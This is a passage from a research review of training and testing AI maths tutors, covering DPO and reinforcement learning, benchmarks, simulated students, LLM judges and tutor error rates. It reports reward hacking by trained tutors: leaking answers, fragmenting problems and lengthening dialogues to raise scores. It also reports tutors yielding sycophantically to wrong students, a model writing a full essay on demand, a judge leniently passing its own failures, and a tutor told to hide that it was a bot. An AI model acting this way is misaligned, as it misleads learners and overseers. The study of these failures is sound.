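*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) argues that existing constitutions mainly reward replies that avoid friction, such as those a polite and friendly person would give. It proposes principles that value "productive friction", including correcting misunderstandings when the user resists and encouraging her to solve problems herself. The criticism fits the short early principles better than Anthropic's current constitution, which already addresses unhealthy reliance. But the proposal is a more useful guide for writing a tutor's constitution than most of the 25 principles for teenagers, because it covers what to do when the student objects.

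### Learning from preferred replies

The closest methods researchers have tried also train on preferences, but those preferences come from people, a stronger model or a prediction of what the student will do next.

*Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) reports that Google used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make LearnLM better at following the teaching instructions in its system prompt. A developer can therefore ask for hints in one course and worked examples in another. Collecting enough human judgements is expensive, so university groups have mostly looked for substitutes.

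In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play both student and tutor in conversations about biology. The tutor had to record how it evaluated the student's answer, what action it would take and which part of the problem they had reached. A smaller fine-tuned model replied to the same messages and recorded the same three things. Where the two models' records differed, the researchers marked GPT-4's reply as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected.

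They then tried several ways of training on these pairs, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. DPO reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the model's probabilities of producing the preferred and rejected replies, and π_ref denotes the same probabilities before this stage of training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. The loss starts at 0.693 and, with β at 0.1, falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of a hint and halves that of the full solution.

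The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose from 64% after imitation training to 77% after DPO. Accuracy was measured as agreement with GPT-4's records on new conversations, so a model that copied any mistaken ideas GPT-4 had about good teaching would still have scored well.

*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) based preferences between tutor replies partly on their predicted effect on the student. At each turn, the researchers collected replies from a human tutor and three language models. For each reply, a student model predicted the probability that the student's next answer would be correct, and GPT-4o graded the reply against a teaching rubric. The researchers averaged the two scores and formed a preference pair whenever two replies' averages differed by more than 0.1. After DPO on 9,662 of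 these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B produced replies with a predicted probability of a correct next answer of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. Its rubric score was about the same as GPT-4o's.

The gain came mainly from easier tasks. In one dialogue, a student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half-dozen. GPT-4o explained the profit on each half-dozen and asked her to recalculate the total, and the student model predicted a 0.59 chance of success. The trained tutor instead asked for $50 divided by 2, and the predicted chance was 0.84. That may be a sensible next step for a confused student, but the tutor has already made the harder decision about what to divide. Scarlatos and colleagues did not test the tutor with real students, and the student model used to measure the gain had also helped choose the training pairs.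 Two human annotators ranked the trained tutor's replies highest on average, but their individual rankings barely agreed.

### Rewarding whole conversations

A tutor can spread a solution over five replies, none of which reveals much by itself. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues therefore gave their reward to complete conversations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the simulated student. The two models held eight conversations about each problem. After each one, the student model tried the problem several times with the conversation still in view, and its share of correct answers became the solve rate, r_sol. A third model judged the conversation for answer leakage and helpfulness, twice each. The teaching score, r_ped, was 1 if all four verdicts were favourable and 0 otherwise. The paper combines the scores like this:

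r(a_T | s_T) = r_sol(a_T | s_T) + (r_ped(a_T | s_T) − 1) · λ

The term a_T is the last turn and s_T is everything before it, so together they cover the whole conversation. The penalty weight λ sets how much an unfavourable verdict lowers the reward. Training compares the eight rewards for a problem and makes the tutor's replies in the higher-reward conversations more likely.

Suppose a tutor that leaks the answer reaches a solve rate of 0.8, and one that gives hints reaches 0.5. The judges reject the leaking tutor, so its reward is 0.8 + (0 − 1)λ, or 0.8 − λ. They accept the hinting tutor, so its reward is 0.5 + (1 − 1)λ, or 0.5 for any λ. The leaking tutor has the higher reward when λ is 0, the two tie when λ is 0.3, and the hinting tutor has the higher reward above that. When λ is 0.75, the hinting tutor's reward is 0.5 and the leaking tutor's is 0.05.

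The penalty λ deters leaking only when it exceeds the gap between the solve rates with leaked answers and with hints. On a very hard problem, those rates might be 0.9 and 0.1, so λ would have to exceed 0.8. A moderate penalty can therefore stop leaks on ordinary problems while leaking still earns the tutor more reward on the problems where students struggle most.

On 500 new problems, the results were:

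| Tutor | Gain in solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Same model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
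| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With a penalty of 0.75, the trained tutor beat its untrained version on both measures. LearnLM almost never gave away the answer, but the simulated student gained little from it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect it withholds too much help.

Leakage didn't fall steadily as the penalty rose. When λ is above 1, a rejected conversation always gets a lower reward than an accepted one, yet the tutor trained with λ = 1.25 still leaked in 15.1% of conversations. It isn't clear that a higher penalty would have fixed this. The model that judged leakage during training may have missed cases that a different judge caught in the final test, or training may not have fully removed the tutor's tendency to leak.

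In *PEARL* (May 2026), Chang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the single teaching verdict with a set of scores. They rewarded a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on eight dimensions: accuracy, control of leakage, completeness, cognitive load, Socratic guidance, metacognition, adaptation to the student and emotional support. If the tutor did not finish the lesson, it earned no reward for anything else. Some dimensions' scores vary much more than others and could dominate a simple average, so the researchers put all the scores on a common scale before combining them.

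Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the training, graded the results out of 100. The score for leakage control rose from 41.1 to 76.5, and the average across all eight dimensions rose from 69.1 to 84.2. GPT-5.1 with a Socratic prompt scored only 51.6 for leakage control, so prompting was weak with this model as well as with GPT-4o.

Experienced teachers then compared whole conversations without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred PEARL in 64% of comparisons with its untrained version and preferred the untrained version in 31%. They preferred GPT-5.1 in 52% of its comparisons with PEARL and preferred PEARL in 38%, even though GPT-5.1 leaked more. Either the teachers gave leakage less weight than it had in the scoring, or GPT-5.1's other strengths made up for it.

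The model that supplied PEARL's rewards agreed with teachers on 82.0% of a separate set of 300 pairs, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.1 and 50.7% for the reward model from *MathTutorBench*. GPT-5.1, a general model not trained specifically to judge teaching, is now much better at it than *MathTutorBench* would suggest. This makes constitutional training of a tutor look more practical than in early 2025.

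### What training does to accuracy

Training on tutoring conversations can make a model less truthful, especially if it learns to write the student's lines. In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) trained Vicuna, an early open model, to produce the student's side of biology conversations, including misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, the smaller version's accuracy on questions with one right answer fell from 32.9% to 23.8%. A control model trained on the tutor's side scored 34.6%, although its written answers matched the reference answers less well than before. When the researchers put special markers around the student's lines to help the model distinguish imitation from fact, accuracy partly recovered, to 29.3%.

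Training a model to imitate good tutors can make it less accurate. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of their model on conversations that the judges had accepted, its score on a standard school maths test fell from 86.8% to 79.5%. A version trained by reinforcement learning kept 86.1%. On the scale of PEARL's own reward model, its tutor's accuracy likewise fell from 87.9 to 79.7 after imitation training with an older student simulator, and to 83.5 with the new one. It had risen to 94.0 by the end of reinforcement learning.

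Petukhova and colleagues found the opposite pattern in GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. Imitation training raised the share of factually correct replies from 38.1% to 84.4%, as judged by GPT-5, and DPO then lowered it to 66.7%. Most of the drop came when the student had been right, where the share fell from 92.5% to 63.2%. The preference pairs all came from student solutions with mistakes, so the model may well have learned to tell students they were wrong even when they were right, which does more harm than giving away a step.

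The same procedure barely changed the factual accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model that often failed by copying a wrong number. Petukhova and colleagues added 20,000 pairs of replies in which the rejected one had different numbers, and the share of correct replies rose from 60.1% to 70.1%. They also got better results by giving the tutor the correct solution and telling it whether the student was right. A school can do the same for set homework, because the teacher already has the answers.

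### Rewards that a tutor can earn without teaching

Reinforcement learning finds whatever behaviour raises the reward, and when the designer didn't intend that behaviour, researchers call it reward hacking. With a penalty of 0, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tutor raised the solve rate more than any of their other trained versions, by giving away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. Tutors with low penalties also broke problems into fragments as small as "2+3=?", even when prompted not to, so students could answer every question correctly without having to decide what to add.

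Chang and colleagues saw a different shortcut when they first applied reinforcement learning. The tutor's scores for guidance and metacognition rose sharply, but the average conversation grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. A student would have felt that the tutor was dragging out the conversation. Each extra round probably gave the tutor another chance to ask a good question or prompt some reflection.

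Their remedy was a small penalty for length. They sorted scores into five bands and let extra turns reduce only the part of a score above the bottom of its band. A dialogue with a score of 0.9, in the band from 0.8 to 1, would drop to about 0.88 if it ran ten turns longer than the shortest complete one, but it would still beat any dialogue in a lower band. The average length returned to 6.9 rounds and the overall score rose slightly, though guidance got somewhat worse.

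The reward also depends on the simulated student. *StudentSim* (September 2026) tested this with chess tutors, because software can measure the quality of a chess move. One tutor was rewarded based on the move GPT-5.4 made as the student after reading the tutor's advice. Another trained with a specially built student model, which also scored the explanation. Human raters rated the second tutor higher for accuracy, guidance and personalisation, and 28.4% of the first tutor's replies contained a misleading factual error. How closely any of these simulated students resembles a real one is a separate question.

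Even with a realistic simulated student, the solve-rate reward would not fully measure learning. The student model's parameters stay fixed, so all it gains from the tutor is a transcript to read. If the tutor writes "x = 17", the student can copy it and the solve rate goes up. If the researchers remove the transcript to imitate an unaided test, the student model performs as it did before the lesson. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning requires a delayed test on new problems, which their reward does not include. A designer could partly fix this by leaving the transcript in view but scoring the student on a different equation, such as 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4. The student could then no longer succeed by copying 17, but it could still succeed by copying the method line by line.

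## Tests of tutors without real students

Developers use simulated students and LLM judges to help train tutors and to do much of the testing. Studies with real learners are slow and expensive and need ethical approval, so a developer who wants to compare ten versions of a tutor within a week needs a test without real learners.

The simplest test uses a fixed dialogue that stops just after a student's message. The tutor writes the next reply, and a person or an LLM judge scores it against a rubric. With the bracket problem, the dialogue might stop where the student has written 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and x = 9. A typical rubric has three criteria: the reply should identify her mistake, give her something useful to do next and avoid revealing the answer. A full solution fails the third criterion. "Not quite, have another look" meets the third but fails the first two. Asking her what the 3 multiplies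 meets all three.

Every tutor is given the same dialogue, so the scores are easy to compare. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) applies this design to school maths and scores replies against six teaching principles. This design tests only one reply, but a tutor may give a good hint and then hand over the answer two messages later. Other tests therefore use a simulated student or a prepared script to continue the conversation.

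### Solving a problem and teaching it

*MathTutorBench*, from February 2025, has seven tasks. Some test whether the tutor can solve a problem or find the first wrong step in a student's solution. In others, the tutor writes the next reply in a tutoring conversation, and a small reward model compares it with a human teacher's reply at the same point. The tutor's score is the share of these comparisons it wins. All the scores below run from 0 to 1.

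| Model | Solving problems | Locating the first mistake | Wins against the teacher | Wins in longer dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Qwen2.5-Math, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, solved nearly as many problems as GPT-4o but almost never wrote a better reply than the teacher. The small Llama model solved far fewer problems but taught as well as LearnLM, at least in short dialogues. GPT-4o solved nine problems in ten but usually failed to find a student's first mistake.

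*MathTutorBench* compared only eight models, and one of them, LearnLM, came first for solving and joint first for teaching, so the paper goes too far in calling this finding a trade-off between expertise and teaching. The scores do show that a developer can't infer one ability from the other. The teaching scores also depend on the reward model's training data, which ranked a reply lower if it contained part of the solution, so a tutor will tend to lose points for showing a stuck beginner one worked step.

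These models are now old, but Chang and colleagues compared PEARL with newer ones. GPT-5.1, which did poorly at leakage control, scored 94.1 out of 100 for accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash did well on both, with 97.1 for accuracy and 80.4 for leakage control, but scored only 57.8 for getting students to reflect on their own thinking. The gap between accuracy and leakage control has therefore narrowed for at least one model, though the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also comes from Google.

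### Tests that put the tutor under pressure

*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) treats bad teaching as a safety problem, even when the tutor's answer is correct and clear. Its benchmark covers maths, physics and chemistry, and divides such failures into 11 categories and 48 narrower risks. It contains 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer scripts. In each script, a student starts with a legitimate problem and pushes the tutor towards a particular failure over five to eight messages. GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the tutor's replies by majority vote.

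The best-known result is that "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in the longer ones. The label is misleading, because the category covers only the student's relationship with the tutor: too much trust, loss of agency, dependence and emotional attachment. Harm averaged over all 11 categories rose much less, by 6 points in physics and chemistry and 11 in maths. The steep rise still matters for studying over-dependence, because it suggests that single-exchange tests will miss most of the problem.

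Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, and many of them were already old in March 2026. The other was GPT-5-mini. In its longer conversations, the judges found false or misleading information in 0% to 6% of cases, depending on the subject, but relationship harm in 88% to 93%. Larger models weren't reliably less harmful. In 33 comparisons between the largest and smallest Qwen2.5 models, the largest did less harm in 17, more in 14 and the same amount in two.

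None of these percentages estimates how often a tutor fails in ordinary use, because Hazra and colleagues designed the questions to provoke failures and had GPT-5.2 filter out those that weren't risky enough. The "learning gains" they report call for even more caution, because a language model judged from the transcript whether the student could have learned more, although the student's messages were scripted and couldn't change in response to good teaching.

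### A test of support for autonomy

The most recent large test is *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026). They collected 809 measures of how a model treats its user from 26 benchmarks and applied them to ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, once as a teenager and once as an adult, in conversations of up to six turns. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether a specified behaviour had occurred.

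Some measures cover good behaviour, such as guiding a student towards her own solution, and others cover bad behaviour, such as doing the task for her without teaching her anything. Learning and skill development came last of 14 areas on both counts. The models showed the good behaviour in 45.9% of conversations and avoided the bad in 16.3%. The figures for agency and purpose were 56.0% and 43.9%. On the public scorecard, GPT-5.6 Luna got an F for promoting learning and Claude Sonnet 5 got a D−.

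In one conversation, a simulated university student short of time asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas. Under pressure, it supplied the thesis, the outline and then the whole essay, which it called "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations, so it evidently had a firm rule against fabrication but not against doing the student's thinking.

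Models offered small steps to try alone 26.7 percentage points less often to teenagers than to adults, and encouraged reflection 10 points less often. With three scenarios and ten models, each measure has 30 conversations per age group, so the 26.7-point gap is a difference of eight conversations. Across all measures, the models did slightly better with teenagers.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the models as developers receive them, without the learning modes that some companies build into their products. Their results therefore describe open chatbots under pressure from a persistent user, and a guided tutor built on the same model could do much better. No model ever avoided the bad behaviour on a set of measures about intruding on people's planning. This looks more like a fault in the test, and the researchers want to check the rubric and the judgements before attributing the result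 to the models.

### How far LLM judges agree with people

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the ImpactBench conversations. On the four measures that several experts had rated, the judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa was 0.667, which implies a chance agreement of 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.667. The judge's agreement was therefore two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect.

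Pairs of experts gave the same verdict in only 44.4% to 73.3% of cases, depending on the measure, and they agreed least about scaffolded learning, the measure closest to tutoring. When experts are split on whether a reply supports a learner, a judge that matches their majority verdict agrees with only a narrow majority. The judge was also not fully consistent. It assessed the same 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them.

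In *SafeTutors*, two doctoral students with teaching experience labelled 900 single replies and 300 conversations to check the judges. Hazra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, but this may measure the two students' agreement with each other rather than with the judges. The reward model in *MathTutorBench* had an easier task, picking between a novice teacher's reply and an expert's revision of it. The final version of the model picked the expert's revision in 84% of pairs.

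A judge may also share the preferences of the models it grades. In ImpactBench, GPT-5.6 Luna judged its own conversations, and Luna and the related model GPT-5.6 Terra took the top two places overall. The ranking may well be right, but a second judge from another company would have made it more convincing. Adak and colleagues found in their review that LLM judges match human labels on some aspects of teaching but not others, so an overall agreement figure can hide a weakness on the aspect a school cares about.

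### Where simulated students differ from real ones

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with real ones. The researchers took about 2,000 online conversations between middle-school pupils and trained maths tutors, stopped each at a pupil's turn, and had a model write the pupil's next message. They then compared it with what the pupil had actually written.

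One of their simulated students was GPT-4.1, given almost the same prompt that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used to train their tutor. It did the same kind of thing as the real pupil, such as offering a maths answer, in 50% of turns, and matched the pupil on whether an answer was right or wrong in 59%. When the pupil had made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one only 2.2% of the time. GPT-5 mini, which could reason before replying and had been given the marking criteria, did so 0.9% of the time.

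Small models fine-tuned on the real conversations did better. They took the same kind of action as the real student in about two-thirds of turns and made the same mistake in up to 8.2%. Further training on the researchers' combined score improved most measures but made the models worse at reproducing students' mistakes. This is a problem for tutoring because the mistake is usually what the tutor has to respond to.

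Matching a pupil's exact error is a demanding test for a simulated student. A pupil who writes 3x − 4 could as easily have written 3x + 12, and a simulated student who makes the second mistake is still believable. But the low figures mean that a tutor's success with simulated mistakes is weak evidence of how it will handle real pupils' mistakes.

Simulated students are also too attentive. Adak and colleagues cite work by Daria Martynova and colleagues (2025) in which teachers found simulated students unrealistic in their attentiveness, language, emotions and consistency. A language model processes every word of a hint, but a real pupil may skim it, misread it or give up.

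A model playing a confused student can usually solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, so it may stop acting confused after any reasonable hint. The hint then seems to have taught something the model already knew. Adak and colleagues call this "fake confusion", when the simulated misunderstanding reflects no real gap in knowledge or clears up too fast. They list it with other hazards that make a tutor look better than it is, such as using related models as the student and the judge. Simulated users built to press for answers can instead make a tutor look worse than it would with ordinary pupils.

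Scarlatos and colleagues tested simulated students' replies only to hints that human tutors had given, so their comparison can't fully show how well simulated students respond to hints. To choose between two tutors, a developer needs to know how the same student would have responded to a different hint, which no transcript records. Adak and colleagues want researchers to validate a simulated student for each use, because one that is good enough for ranking problems by difficulty may be useless for testing a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

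### Five levels of evidence

Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 studies in their October 2026 review by the strongest claim about learners that each one could support.

| Level | Strongest evidence | Studies whose highest level this is | Studies at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component or a single reply works as intended | 12 | 88 (100%) |
| 2 | The teaching is of good quality | 49 | 76 (86.4%) |
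| 3 | Later behaviour in the task or conversation improves | 17 | 27 (30.7%) |
| 4 | Real students learn | 9 | 10 (11.4%) |
| 5 | Learning transfers to new problems or lasts | 1 | 1 (1.1%) |

More than half the studies stop at level 2, and most of the benchmarks described above are also at that level. Even level 3 doesn't require a real student. The tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained counts as level 3 because of its effect on a simulated student's solve rate.

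Adak and colleagues warn that these percentages are "not failure rates". A paper on judging tutors' replies or building better simulated students may not have been meant to show that anyone learned. The levels also rank the claim rather than the quality of the research, so a careful study at level 2 can be better than a sloppy one at level 4. A fairer comparison includes only the 62 studies whose tutor followed an explicit teaching strategy. Ten of those (16.1%) measured learning in real students. Among the 34 studies that reported some later outcome, the share was 29.4%, and only one tested transfer or delayed retention.

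Schools can use these tests to check whether a tutor follows its own rules, without exposing pupils to bad lessons. Suppose the tutor must ask for one attempt, then give one hint, a worked example and finally the full solution. A developer can run 200 simulated students through the tutor, some honest and some pushy, and count the conversations in which it breaks that order. Someone on the staff should read a sample of the transcripts, since the judge will make mistakes. A high failure count is a good reason not to buy the tutor.

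A tutor that follows the rule perfectly would get the same low count whether or not the rule is a good one. One hint may be too few for most 13-year-olds, or the worked example may teach them so well that the hint before it wastes their time. *StudentBench* (2026) uses a method that could show whether the rule is good. Real students have a live lesson with an AI or human tutor and then take a test without help.

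## How often tutors are wrong and whether students notice

A tutor can follow every rule in its system prompt and still mislead a student. It may state something false or misjudge her work. For example, if she simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, her answer is right but her method is invalid, and a tutor that just replies "correct" has missed the problem. It may also correctly tell her that she is wrong, then agree with her when she insists. Today's models state far fewer falsehoods than those of 2023, but the evidence is less encouraging on how well they diagnose students' mistakes and whether they maintain correct feedback when students object.

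### False statements

In 2024, Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari published an early measurement of ChatGPT's error rate on math problems. According to The Hechinger Report, the version they tested got 47% of intermediate algebra problems wrong, 27% of college algebra problems and 29% of statistics problems. They then asked it each question several times and kept the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The error rate fell to 2% in both algebra courses but only to 13% in statistics. The method corrects scattered mistakes but not ones the model repeats each time. Pardos and Bhandari found that students learned as much from ChatGPT's help as from help written by human tutors.

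Tutors were less accurate in other subjects than in algebra. In *The promise and limits of LLMs in constructing proofs and hints* (2025), the best of four models wrote hints for 1,050 points in students' logic proofs, and 75% of the hints were accurate. The newer models in the benchmarks above do much better.

False statements may no longer be the most common fault in practice. *EduWild* (2026) examined 900 real conversations between adult learners and chatbots that teachers had set up. The chatbots broke the teachers' instructions about the order and limits of the lesson more often than they gave incorrect information. An LLM judge coded the conversations and may have missed errors that it would have made itself.

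### The LearnLM trial on Eedi

The most detailed record of errors in real lessons comes from a trial that Google and Eedi, a maths platform for schools, ran in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. They reported it that December in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

The platform gave students help whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. For 91 students, this was a pre-written hint that matched their wrong answer. The other 74 got a live chat, randomly assigned each time to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM with a human supervisor. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, read every message LearnLM drafted and could send, edit or replace it. Students could not tell which kind of chat they were in, and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. However, students had agreed beforehand that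 their tutors might use AI.

LearnLM, in a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, drafted 3,617 messages. Human tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% counting those with edits of only one or two characters, which mostly removed or swapped an emoji. Of all the edits, 44.3% changed the pace of the lesson, often to let a student who had the right answer move on. Another 33.6% made the facts or context clearer, and 19.5% adjusted the tone.

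After the trial, the tutors reviewed the drafts they had changed. They found nothing harmful, but they found factual errors in five drafts, or 0.14% of all drafts. Three misreported the student's answer. In one of these, the student had chosen "Impossible" on a probability question and LearnLM wrote as though they had chosen "Certain". A fourth draft asked for three numbers when there were two, and the fifth contained a stray Chinese word for triangles.

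The true rate may be higher, because this review did not cover the 2,691 drafts that tutors had approved and so could not find errors they had missed. "Factual error" was also a narrow category. Tutors edited about 310 drafts for clarity. In one, the tutor replaced a question about what subtracting 0 from 20 "tells you in this context" with one about how many students were in the class. LearnLM's question wasn't false, but it could easily have confused a student.

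The learning results, adjusted for students' earlier performance, were:

| Students who… | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected their mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of chat were clearly better than the hints at helping students correct the immediate mistake. On the first question of the next unit, the closest thing in the trial to an unaided test, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points. The true difference very probably lies between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), so LearnLM was probably better, but the trial does not rule out a small advantage for the human tutors. The analysis counted only students who reached the next unit on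 the same day, so it does not show whether the learning lasted.

### What human review leaves unknown

A teacher read every message LearnLM wrote in the trial and changed about a quarter of them, so the learning results come from LearnLM and its supervisor together. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* says the trial suggests that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", but the trial did not test LearnLM without a supervisor. A commenter on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* points out that LearnLM's messages had a second reader, unlike the human tutors' messages.

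Without supervisors, students might have given up more often. All five human tutors the researchers interviewed described stepping in when LearnLM kept questioning a student who had lost patience. Errors might also have accumulated, because an AI tutor that misreads a student's answer as "Certain" will ask its next few questions about a mistake the student never made.

LearnLM also had an unusual amount of help. Each wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, and the prompt gave LearnLM the student's choice, the misconception behind it and an explanation of the correct answer. A student who types her own working into a chatbot supplies none of this, so the trial provides little evidence about whether LearnLM could have diagnosed the mistakes itself.

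No More Marking, a company that works on assessing writing, calculated that at an error rate of 0.14%, a student who used the tutor in every maths lesson would meet about 12 errors a year. The calculation assumes 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks a year. The trial did not report how often the human tutors made mistakes, so we don't know whether a student would meet more or fewer errors with a person.

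### Wrong diagnoses

Models do much worse when they have to judge the student's work themselves. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to assess single steps in logic proofs. They used language models to simulate the students and checked the seven models' verdicts against a complete map of the valid proofs. The models almost always recognised a step on the shortest route, but they had trouble with mistakes and with valid steps on a longer route. In algebra, a valid step on a longer route might be to start solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 by dividing both sides by 3.

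| Model | Valid longer steps it called wrong | Wrong steps it called valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 6% |

Gemini accepted nearly everything and Llama rejected nearly everything, so neither was distinguishing correct work from incorrect work. Giving the models the full expert solution barely changed their verdicts, and their feedback often steered students with a valid alternative back to the expert one. All seven models are now old, so the rates are probably out of date.

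*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found a similar weakness in ordinary maths. Models struggled to locate a student's first mistake even when given a correct solution. The mistake is easier to find by comparing the student's work with a corrected version of it, because a standard solution may use a different method.

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models and found that being good at noticing mistakes did not guarantee being good at identifying the misconceptions behind them. Mistral 7B was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones in a mixed set of dialogues, but it identified the correct misconception from a list of 55 at most 25.5% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B was only moderately good at noticing mistakes but identified the correct misconception in 54.5% of cases.

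The models recognised 44% of correct answers when they saw only the student's last message, but only 20% when they saw the whole conversation, because the extra context made them more likely to call any answer wrong. This tendency looks like an improvement on datasets that contain only wrong answers.

Lee and colleagues also gave the tutors a diagnosis before the lesson, sometimes correct and sometimes deliberately wrong. The simulated student's success on a later problem barely changed. The models therefore seem to have taught in much the same way whichever diagnosis they received, whereas a human teacher who believed a wrong one would probably teach the wrong lesson. Larger models may make better use of a diagnosis, but schools shouldn't assume that a tutor will act on information just because it is in the prompt.

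### Agreeing with a student who is wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) measured it in tutoring with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A scripted student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, the student pushed back, and the tutor replied again. The study assessed only this second reply. The misconceptions came from six subjects, and the two tutors gave 4,529 usable second replies.

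Both tutors gave in about 14% of the time, but to different kinds of pressure:

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Says her notes or teacher support her | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told she is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Defends herself with advanced ideas that don't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |

How often the tutors gave in also depended on the subject. Claude gave in to misplaced advanced ideas in 30.2% of chemistry cases, and GPT-5.2 gave in to students who wanted to save face in 28.6% of economics cases. The tutors did not generally give in more often to confident students than to hesitant ones. Claude gave in to misplaced advanced ideas most often when the student had stated the misconception tentatively (27.0% of cases).

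The two models also served as judges, and the human reviewers disagreed with GPT-5.2 in particular. It passed all 322 of its own replies that counted as sycophantic in the final results. This was probably leniency more than favouritism, because it also missed most of Claude's failures. The reviewers also checked 98 replies that both models had passed, and overturned the verdict on 10. If that rate held for all such replies, the tutors would have given in more than 20% of the time. However, the reviewers were Kasneci and Kasneci themselves, and whether a reply gently corrects the student or gives in is partly a matter of judgement.

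One could reasonably object to calling all this a failure, because a tutor should usually follow a teacher's notation and a harsh correction can make a student give up. Kasneci and Kasneci accept both points and count a reply as sycophantic only if it endorses or seriously blurs a misconception the tutor ought to correct. They also describe their figures as a warning to check before deployment, since real students may press a tutor less often or differently. Tutors can also make the opposite mistake. Preference training made Petukhova and colleagues' small tutor worse at handling correct answers.

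### Accuracy in other languages

Much less is known about tutors that work in languages other than English. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) ran 352 experiments in 11 languages, with four models and simulated students. Feedback centred on English could improve the students' results, but the best set-up depended on both the language and the model. The experiments measured whether a simulated student solved the problem, not how often the tutor was wrong. The LearnLM trial does not fill this gap, because at most 11% of pupils in any of its schools spoke English as an additional language. A school that teaches in Welsh or Turkish would have to check a sample of the tutor's replies itself.

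### What happens when the chatbot is wrong

*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether learners notice a chatbot's errors. The researchers built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic a learner was studying. While working through practice problems, the 177 college students and adult learners could ask the chatbot for help, read an online textbook or search the web. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it correctly.

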